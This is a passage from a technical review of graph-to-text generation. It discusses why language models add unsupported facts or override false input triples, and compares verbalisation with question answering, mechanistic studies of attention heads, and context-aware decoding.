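| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 / 1.76 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 28.8% / 19.6% |

For all four models, GPT-4 marked more contradictions than the crowdworkers did but fewer additions. GPT-4 may therefore have had the same weakness as the 2026 judges. But the crowdworkers aren't a perfect standard, since when two of them marked the same texts, they agreed only weakly on which words were wrong.

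The pattern of errors for the Wikidata graphs was very different from that for the five domains combined, with an average of 1.01 uncheckable facts per text and only 0.11 incorrect ones. Kasner and Dušek suggest that models tend to add information when the input is simple. A weather record with thousands of tokens gives a model many chances to make mistakes, while a small graph gives it little to write about unless it adds something. These models are long out of date, but Nemotron similarly made a few additions and no contradictions.

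Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, studied how the prompt affects such errors on WebNLG. Their simplest prompt was "Translate from graph to text", while their most elaborate one combined an instruction to use only information in the graph with worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. They scored the texts with AlignScore, a model that estimates from 0 to 1 how well one text supports another. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.89 with the simple prompt to 0.95 with the elaborate one, while Llama 3 8B's hardly changed, from 0.896 to 0.902. The prompts differ in several ways, so the gain can't be attributed to the ban on outside information alone, and there are no human ratings to confirm the scores.

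The elaborate prompt also instructed the model to "validate each written fact" and correct mistakes silently. This is probably harmless when the graph's facts are true, but it could lead a model to replace false ones.

One of their examples weakly suggests that these models do not tend to add facts from memory. The graph gives Nie Haisheng's birth date and his occupation, fighter pilot. With the simple prompt, Llama 3 added that "he is a professional aviator", which follows from the occupation alone. Nie is much better known as a Chinese astronaut, which is the fact one would most expect a model to add from memory, but none of the twelve printed outputs from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mentions it.

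Most of the example errors that Iarosh and colleagues give come from P², the T5-based winner of the 2020 competition, and are similar to the errors T5-large makes. For example, P² named a film's composer as its writer and left out one of a person's two places of residence.

### Training texts that contain more than their graphs

A fine-tuned model may add facts missing from the graph because its training texts do. WebNLG's writers had to keep to the triples, but larger datasets pair graphs with sentences that people wrote for other purposes. *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of these, GraphNarrative. Each of its 8.7 million pairs combines a Wikipedia sentence with the matching triples from Freebase, a public graph.

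The sentences often include facts that are not in the triples. One describes FlyBack, a backup program for Linux that is based on Git and "modeled loosely after Apple's Time Machine". The graph contains the type of software, the operating system and the link to Git, but nothing about Apple. Fine-tuning still rewards the model for writing about Time Machine, which it can do only by recalling the fact or by guessing. Over millions of such pairs of graphs and sentences, the model learns what sentences of each type usually contain, such as an age after a death or a year before the word "film".

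Shi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by cutting the sentences:

1. A parser works out the grammatical links between the words and arranges them in a tree.
2. For each triple, the program finds the shortest path through the tree from the subject to the object.
3. It keeps everything from the leftmost to the rightmost word on any of these paths and deletes the rest.

The FlyBack sentence then ends at "Git" and no longer mentions Apple. The method can't remove anything from the middle of a sentence, so this one still calls the program "open-source", which isn't in the graph either.

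The researchers fine-tuned one T5-large on the original sentences and another on the trimmed ones. Three people then counted the errors in 100 training sentences of each kind and in the texts that each model wrote for 100 test graphs. These are the averages per text, with grammar on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Original sentences | Trimmed sentences | Model trained on original | Model trained on trimmed |
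|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entities | 1.163 | 0.306 | 1.643 | 0.260 |
| Unsupported relations | 1.340 | 0.453 | 1.363 | 0.300 |
| Omitted relations | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.240 | 0.370 |
| Grammar | 4.793 | 4.613 | 4.613 | 4.356 |

Trimming reduced the unsupported entities in the models' texts by 84% and the unsupported relations by 78%, but it also made the grammar slightly worse and increased omissions. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so the large drop can't come from a difference in the facts they learned in pretraining. It is strong evidence that a tendency learned in fine-tuning determines how much a model adds.

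But the experiment doesn't show where the added details come from. The untrimmed sentences contain facts that the model could have memorised during fine-tuning, and trimming removed many of them. The printed examples point more towards guessing. The model trained on the original sentences was given a single triple that places Arthur Morry's death in Brisbane, and it wrote that he died in "Brisbane, Queensland, aged 79". Queensland is correct, but the researchers list the age as a fabrication. The same model described *Goldie Gets Along* as "a 1951 American comedy film", but the year is wrong. Shi and colleagues also quote an earlier model, trained on similar data, that was given only Neff Maiava's birth and death dates and called him "an Albanian actor". He was an American Samoan wrestler. The model had evidently learned that a nationality and a profession follow the dates, but it had not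 stored the right ones.

Models fine-tuned on WebNLG should learn less of this habit of adding facts because its texts are cleaner, which fits the finding of only three elaborations in 110 texts by T5-large. DART may be less clean. In a small human evaluation by Keymanesh and colleagues, T5-large did better on unsupported information than DART's own reference texts, although Priyanka and colleagues consider the mismatch between graphs and reference texts negligible in both datasets.

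Researchers sometimes want the extra information. *KARLA* (2026) uses a prompt to turn triples into encyclopaedic training paragraphs. The prompt allows "bridging world knowledge" as long as only the facts from the triples are labelled. The example graph gives the director Giuseppe Tornatore's birthplace, birth date, occupation and Academy Award, and the paragraph adds that the award was for *Cinema Paradiso*. A model trained on such paragraphs would learn to add facts, but the labels show which facts came from the triples.

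### Additions that come from the prompt

A prompted model hasn't been fine-tuned on mismatched pairs for this task, though it may have learned to add facts from its general training text. Its instructions also affect what it adds. Nemotron's prompt banned "explanations or commentary" but not facts missing from the graph.

The worked examples in the prompt are another possible source of added details. When Kasner and Dušek put a sample text in their prompt, the models used entities from it in texts about unrelated data. Priyanka and colleagues chose the three training graphs most similar to each input, so an example may well have been about the same person or place. A detail that looks like recall could therefore have come from an example. Searching the examples for each of Nemotron's nine elaborations would be an easy way to check.

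A model can also misread the input. Before settling on their final prompt, Priyanka and colleagues tried "Generate text from graph". With that prompt, GPT-5 mini described an asteroid named 66063 1998 RO1 as something that "originated in 1998", a date it had taken from the name.

### Telling recall from guesswork

If an added detail did not come from the prompt, it helps to check whether it is true. A false detail is unlikely to be a stored fact, although a model can store mistakes. The model may also have guessed a true detail correctly, since "American" is a good guess for a film with an English title and "in English" for a book from the United States.

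The share of recalled facts can be estimated by comparing the model with a guesser. Suppose that a share m of the additions are recalled and always true, while the rest are guesses that are true with probability g. The share of true additions, a, is then:

a = m + (1 − m) × g, so m = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If 80% of the nationalities that a model adds are true, and always guessing "American" would be right 60% of the time, then m, the estimated share of additions that are recalled, is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A model that also uses names and titles as clues can guess correctly more often, so this estimate is an upper limit unless the baseline guess uses the same clues.

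A stored fact shouldn't change when the training examples do. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) prints texts from two versions of a system trained on different sets of pairs. From a triple linking the writer Michael Swanwick to the Hugo Award, one version gave him three Writers Guild of America awards and the other mentioned a Golden Globe. Because these additions differ, they look like guesses. Both versions also specified the Hugo for Best Novel, which could be a stored fact or just the best-known category.

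Invented names test memory more directly. If models recalled most additions from memory, the additions should largely disappear for invented entities, but so far they haven't. In the GPT-3.5 test, additions were nearly as common for invented people as for real ones. In the ratings Sedoc and colleagues published, every system with a language model scored worse on No-Additions for fictional graphs than for factual ones.

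The nine newer models that Kochelka and colleagues tested show a similar pattern, but the comparison relies on the models' own labels of which graphs were factual and which were fictional. The judge model, Kimi, found unsupported information in 1.3% of the medium models' texts from graphs they had labelled factual and in 2.4% from graphs they had labelled fictional. For the large models, both figures were 0.6%. For the small models, they were 3.6% and 12.8%, but Tiny Aya, one of the weakest, supplied about four fifths of the small models' fictional labels. Kimi may also have missed many elaborations, as the judges of Nemotron's texts did.

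A model that adds as many details about invented people as about real ones may still use memory for the real ones. For example, a model that habitually states nationalities could recall the right one for a famous director and make one up for an invented director, adding one detail in each case. So an experimenter needs to count the additions for invented entities, which measures the habit, and check whether the additions for real entities are true, which helps to show where the details come from.

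The most informative graphs would be those where the obvious guess is wrong. For example, a graph could give only the country and the title, translated into English, of a novel published in the United States in Spanish. If the model adds that the book is in Spanish, it has almost certainly recalled the fact. If it adds "in English" both for this novel and for an invented title, it is guessing from the country.

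## Why question answering shows more conflict than verbalisation

Models given false graphs rarely wrote the true fact instead, and the effect was weak across nine recent models. Some studies of question answering have found that models ignore their input much more often. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. A model that faithfully writes "Milan is the capital of Italy" from a false graph may still answer "Rome" when asked a question about that graph, so a low rate of overriding in verbalisation doesn't guarantee a low rate in other tasks.

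### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer is a name, date or number, each with a passage containing that answer. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. If the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the country fought, it can't have copied the answer from the passage.

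Their main model was T5, fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a large question dataset from Google. They counted only the questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

The old answer is the true one that the swap removed, and the new answer is the one that replaced it. The researchers also fine-tuned a second T5 on a mixture of original and swapped passages. In each cell, the first figure is for normal training and the second is for training with swaps.

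| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Accuracy on original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% / 2.6% | 70.9% / 64.9% |
| New questions, answer occurs in the training data | 27.1% / 1.9% | 62.7% / 64.2% |
| New questions, answer doesn't occur there | 1.5% / 0.0% | 32.9% / 40.0% |
| NewsQA, a dataset about news articles | 9.3% / 0.6% | 21.4% / 25.8% |

A T5 trained instead on NewsQA relied on memory even more, giving the old answer up to 75% of the time. The ratio also leaves out answers that were neither old nor new, which were common. The swaps may have caused some of these, since human readers found the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

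Most of the memorised answers in this test seem to have come from fine-tuning. The ratio was 27.1% when the answer occurred in the fine-tuning data but only 1.5% when it didn't, although T5 may have seen many of the answers in this second group during pretraining. This fits the suspicion that some of T5's apparent recall on WebNLG came from its fine-tuning data.

T5's fine-tuning probably matters more for the comparison with graphs. A search program supplied the passages, and some didn't contain the answer, so training rewarded T5 for ignoring those passages and recalling the answer. The ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues used worse search results, and became very small when they used only passages known to contain the answer.

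Fine-tuning on WebNLG is much closer to that last case. The graph contains nearly everything in the target text, so training does little to teach the model to use memorised facts. A T5 that verbalises graphs should therefore override its input less than a T5 trained on search results, even if both have stored the same facts.

The graph equivalent of training on swapped passages is fine-tuning on counterfactual graphs. The OSU-CompLing team did this for the GEM shared task, and its ratings still fell on counterfactual graphs, though perhaps only because the content was odd.

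The effect of model size also differs between the two tasks. On questions with familiar answers, Longpre and colleagues found that the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. In the test of nine models on graphs, the largest models had the smallest penalty, but they were instructed to use only the triples, whereas T5 was trained on examples in which the passage was sometimes useless.

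### The same facts in different tasks

Comparing results from separate studies is risky because the facts, models and prompts all differ. Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed only the task. They started with questions that have at least two answers in existing datasets, each with its own passage. For each model, they then kept only the questions to which it already had a settled answer.

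One question is what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. According to one passage, many of them fish. According to another, they work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. If a model's memorised answer is fishing, the first passage agrees with its memory and the second is a plausible conflict. GPT-4o then rewrote passages to create an implausible conflict for each question.

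The researchers put these passages into five tasks:

- Copying: extract the sentence that answers the question.
- Answering from the passage: choose one of four options, using only the passage.
- Answering from memory: choose an option and ignore the passage.
- Combining: give both the passage's answer and the remembered one.
- Comparing: read two conflicting passages and report both answers.

The table gives five open models' scores on the tasks that require a single source. Each cell lists the scores for passages that agree with memory, conflict with it plausibly and conflict with it implausibly, in that order. The copying score is F1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct choices.

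| Model | Copying | Answering from the passage | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 / 77.3 / 85.2 | 65.3 / 28.5 / 38.2 | 62.6 / 18.4 / 51.4 |
| OLMo2 7B | 54.4 / 66.2 / 74.3 | 56.8 / 48.9 / 55.1 | 55.7 / 11.9 / 31.2 |
| OLMo2 13B | 67.4 / 67.3 / 73.4 | 25.9 / 16.0 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 31.6 / 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.1 / 71.4 / 80.4 | 78.8 / 47.2 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 48.5 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.4 / 79.5 / 81.2 | 87.4 / 70.2 / 41.6 | 76.7 / 25.7 / 48.4 |

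Plausible conflict raised the average copying score slightly, from 70.4 to 72.3, but the average score for answering from the passage fell from 62.8 to 42.2. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about 31 points lower when the passages conflicted implausibly with its memory than when they agreed with it.

The drops in the last column are even larger, but there the models were supposed to answer from memory and the passage misled them. GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage was plausible, but only to 71.8% when it was implausible. The same model can therefore rely too much on its memory in one task and too little in another.

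The contrast between copying and answering is less certain than it appears from these averages. If a model copies a 20-word sentence but replaces one name with one it remembers, its F1 score is still 95, so the copying task could miss the kind of override that matters for graphs. Exact match would catch the change, but all the models scored below 2% on it, with or without a conflict.

The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the conflict, because the remembered answer is one of the four options. A model verbalising a graph would have to produce the remembered name without seeing it. A wrong choice isn't always the remembered answer, so the drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure how often memory overrides the input.

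Mistral's drop also disappeared when Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions. With a neutral wording, it chose correctly 44.8% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory and 57.5% of the time when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The relative pattern reversed for Mistral on this task, although the researchers write that it stayed the same across wordings.

Jeripity Venkata's test with clear instructions showed that conflict isn't inevitable in question answering either. The safest conclusion is that copying is fairly robust to conflict, while question answering is only sometimes robust.

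### Where verbalisation belongs

Verbalisation is partly copying and partly interpretation. Given (Italy, capital, Milan), the model can copy "Milan" without checking whether the triple is true. But it has to interpret the triple to work out which place is the capital of which and how to express the relation in English. If Sun and colleagues are right about tasks, memory should affect the relation and its direction more than the object.

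Some earlier results fit this prediction. Replacing objects and other entities caused few errors in the nine-model test, while GPT-4 usually did not follow an instruction that reversed the meaning of a familiar relation. But T5-small repeated most of the reversed facts it was given, and Llama 4 Scout changed a battle's date when it only had to copy it. Copying seems to make models less likely to override the input, but does not seem to prevent it.

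A direct test would use facts that a model has stored and whose relations make sense in both directions. Each fact would have two false versions, one with a new object and one with the direction reversed. If the model corrected the reversed versions more often, that would support the prediction.

The KNOT dataset happens to test verbalisation on facts that models know well. Liu, Yao and colleagues (*Untangle the KNOT*, 2024) built it from small graphs about prominent entities in Wikidata. They replaced one entity in each graph with a very similar one and had GPT-3.5 turn the triples into a document of more than 100 words. Annotators then checked whether each document contained the false fact and whether each question was sound, and discarded the 8% of questions that failed either check.

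So GPT-3.5 apparently failed to state the false fact in at most 8% of cases. This is useful evidence because the entities were famous, whereas many in the other graph tests were obscure. However, the test had no set of true graphs for comparison, and the annotators weren't checking the rest of the document.

The researchers then asked other models questions about these documents. One document says that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, while an older model may have memorised that he plays for Barcelona. To answer which club he plays for, a model only has to extract the club from the document. To answer which league his club plays in, it must combine the document with a stored fact about Inter Miami. To answer where he lives, it must also work out the intermediate step.

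Many of the models did well at extraction but were much less accurate on questions that required reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models tended to answer the hardest questions directly from memory. Some of the errors may not come from conflict, since a model can also fail because it has not stored which league the new club plays in. Still, a model that verbalises a false fact faithfully may not use that fact when it has to draw a conclusion from it.

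### Copying competes with recall

Researchers have also studied how the input and memory compete inside models. Much of this work examines attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. Some heads help copy a word from the input, while others make the model more likely to produce the remembered word.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tested nearly 63,000 pairs of countries and false capitals. Models gave the remembered capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones. Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, gave the remembered capital 43% of the time and the false one from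 the prompt 26% of the time.

They then found a single head that strongly favoured the remembered capital. When they reversed its effect by multiplying its output by −0.7, the model gave the capital from the prompt 86% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. The change didn't work on other kinds of facts, so this head isn't a general switch between memory and input. The change probably failed there because the head mainly promotes geographical words.

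*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models with sentences to complete instead of questions. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small wrote the false name in 96% of cases, while the larger Pythia 6.9B wrote the true one in about 30%. Models wrote the true name mainly because a few attention heads had lowered the score of the false one. Those heads did little to raise the score of the true name.

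These two results suggest that the form of the prompt matters. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They repeated the iPhone experiment, then replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 5% of the unfinished sentences and 49.8% of the questions. The two sets of prompts overlapped but weren't identical, and both included only facts that the model could recall without the false statement.

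Verbalising a triple is more like finishing the repeated sentence. The labels are already in the input, often in an order the sentence can follow, so the model can continue the pattern. A question breaks the pattern, which makes the model more likely to recall a memorised fact. This could explain much of the difference between the two tasks, but GPT-2 small is a tiny model from 2019, and the question format changed the internal scores of the false answer less in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

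Competition between a few heads is also less clear in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer, and disabling it raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They also noticed that many of the original prompts contained the true answer in the product's name, as with "Honda Aviator", so the results from those prompts may partly reflect copying from the name.

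### An encoder-decoder model and sentences made from triples

All of these models are decoder-only, so they process the prompt and the output as one continuous text. T5 and BART instead have a separate encoder for the input. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) is the closest mechanistic study to their case. It examines ATLAS, an encoder-decoder model that answers questions using retrieved documents.

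Each context came from a triple, written out with a template such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]", but with a false object in place of the true one. The tests used only facts that ATLAS could recall correctly without any context. The model still relied more on the context than on its memory.

To find out which words mattered, they used causal tracing:

1. Run the model on the false context and save its internal values.
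2. Run it again on the true context.
3. During the second run, replace the values at one word and layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far this shifts the probabilities towards the false answer.

The values at the object had by far the largest effect, so the model was copying the object. In a second experiment, adding noise to the subject or the relation showed that both help determine whether the model treats the context as relevant, and therefore whether it copies the object.

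Their examples for the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" show how rough this check is. ATLAS answered "Milan" when the context said that Milan became the capital of Sweden in 1634, and "Stockholm" when it said that Milan became the capital of Italy. But it also answered "Milan", with probability 0.98, when the context said only that Milan became well known in Sweden.

To answer a question, a model has to determine whether its input is relevant. Verbalising a graph doesn't require this step because the model should state every triple, which removes one point at which it could use memorised facts instead of the input. The roles of the words also match the earlier division, since the object can be copied but the subject and relation need interpretation.

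The ATLAS results are still only indirect evidence about graph-to-text models, because Farahani and Johansson gave the model ordinary sentences rather than linearised graphs, and it produced short answers. Longpre and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, also tested encoder-decoder models, but they too used ordinary text as input. Researchers could trace copying in verbalisation by applying the same four steps to a fine-tuned T5, using a true and a false version of one linearised graph.

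### Shifting the balance towards the input

Repeating a passage or adding an explanation can make a model follow it more. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on plausible conflicts from 70.2% to 85.5%. Context-aware decoding works on the output probabilities instead, without any further training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the model twice at each step, once with the input and once without it. The new probability of a word y is proportional to:

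P(y | c, x) × [P(y | c, x) / P(y | x)]^α

Here c is the input, such as a passage, and x is the question and the words already written. The fraction is above 1 if the input makes the word more likely. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose a graph lists Milan as the capital of Italy, and the model has written "The capital of Italy is". If Rome and Milan are the only candidates, α = 1 might give:

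| Next word | With the graph | Without it | Adjusted score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Milan | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.8 |

The graph made Milan four times as likely, and the adjustment amplifies that increase enough to make Milan the most likely output. With α = 0.5, Milan's probability would be about 0.62.

On a version of Longpre and colleagues' swapped questions, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, from 9.6% to 37.7%. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, because it already followed most of the passages, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. A fine-tuned graph-to-text model that rarely overrides its input would probably also gain little.

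If the input is wrong, the method makes the error more likely to reach the reader. This is the intended result for a verbaliser, which is supposed to reproduce the graph, but it is a problem for a system that should answer correctly despite a misleading document. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model when the United States normalised relations with China. Without a context, the model correctly answered January 1, 1979. Given a passage about an announcement in 1978, it answered "1978" with both ordinary and context-aware decoding.

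The method can even reject a correct answer that the input supports. Another question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the context named Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding gave that answer, but context-aware decoding gave Richard Harris, the first actor. This can happen because the formula favours words whose probability the context raises, even when another word is still more likely. If the context lowered Gambon's probability from 0.95 to 0.7 and raised Harris's from 0.05 to 0.3, α = 1 would give Harris a probability of 0.78.

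The same could happen with a true graph about a well-known fact, since the model already gives "Rome" a high probability without the triple. Tao and Agrawal reduce the problem by applying the contrastive adjustment selectively. If the predictions with and without the context nearly agree and the model is confident without it, their program ignores the context. Otherwise it uses the ordinary prediction with the context, and adjusts it only if that prediction is uncertain.

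Comparing a model's predictions with and without the graph reveals little about stored facts at the start of a text, because without the graph the model has no information about the topic. Removing only the object of one triple would give a more useful comparison, but the program would have to identify which triple the model was expressing. Liu and colleagues also found that such decoding methods cause "mild amnesia" of other background knowledge, which could be harmful when a relation has an unclear label.
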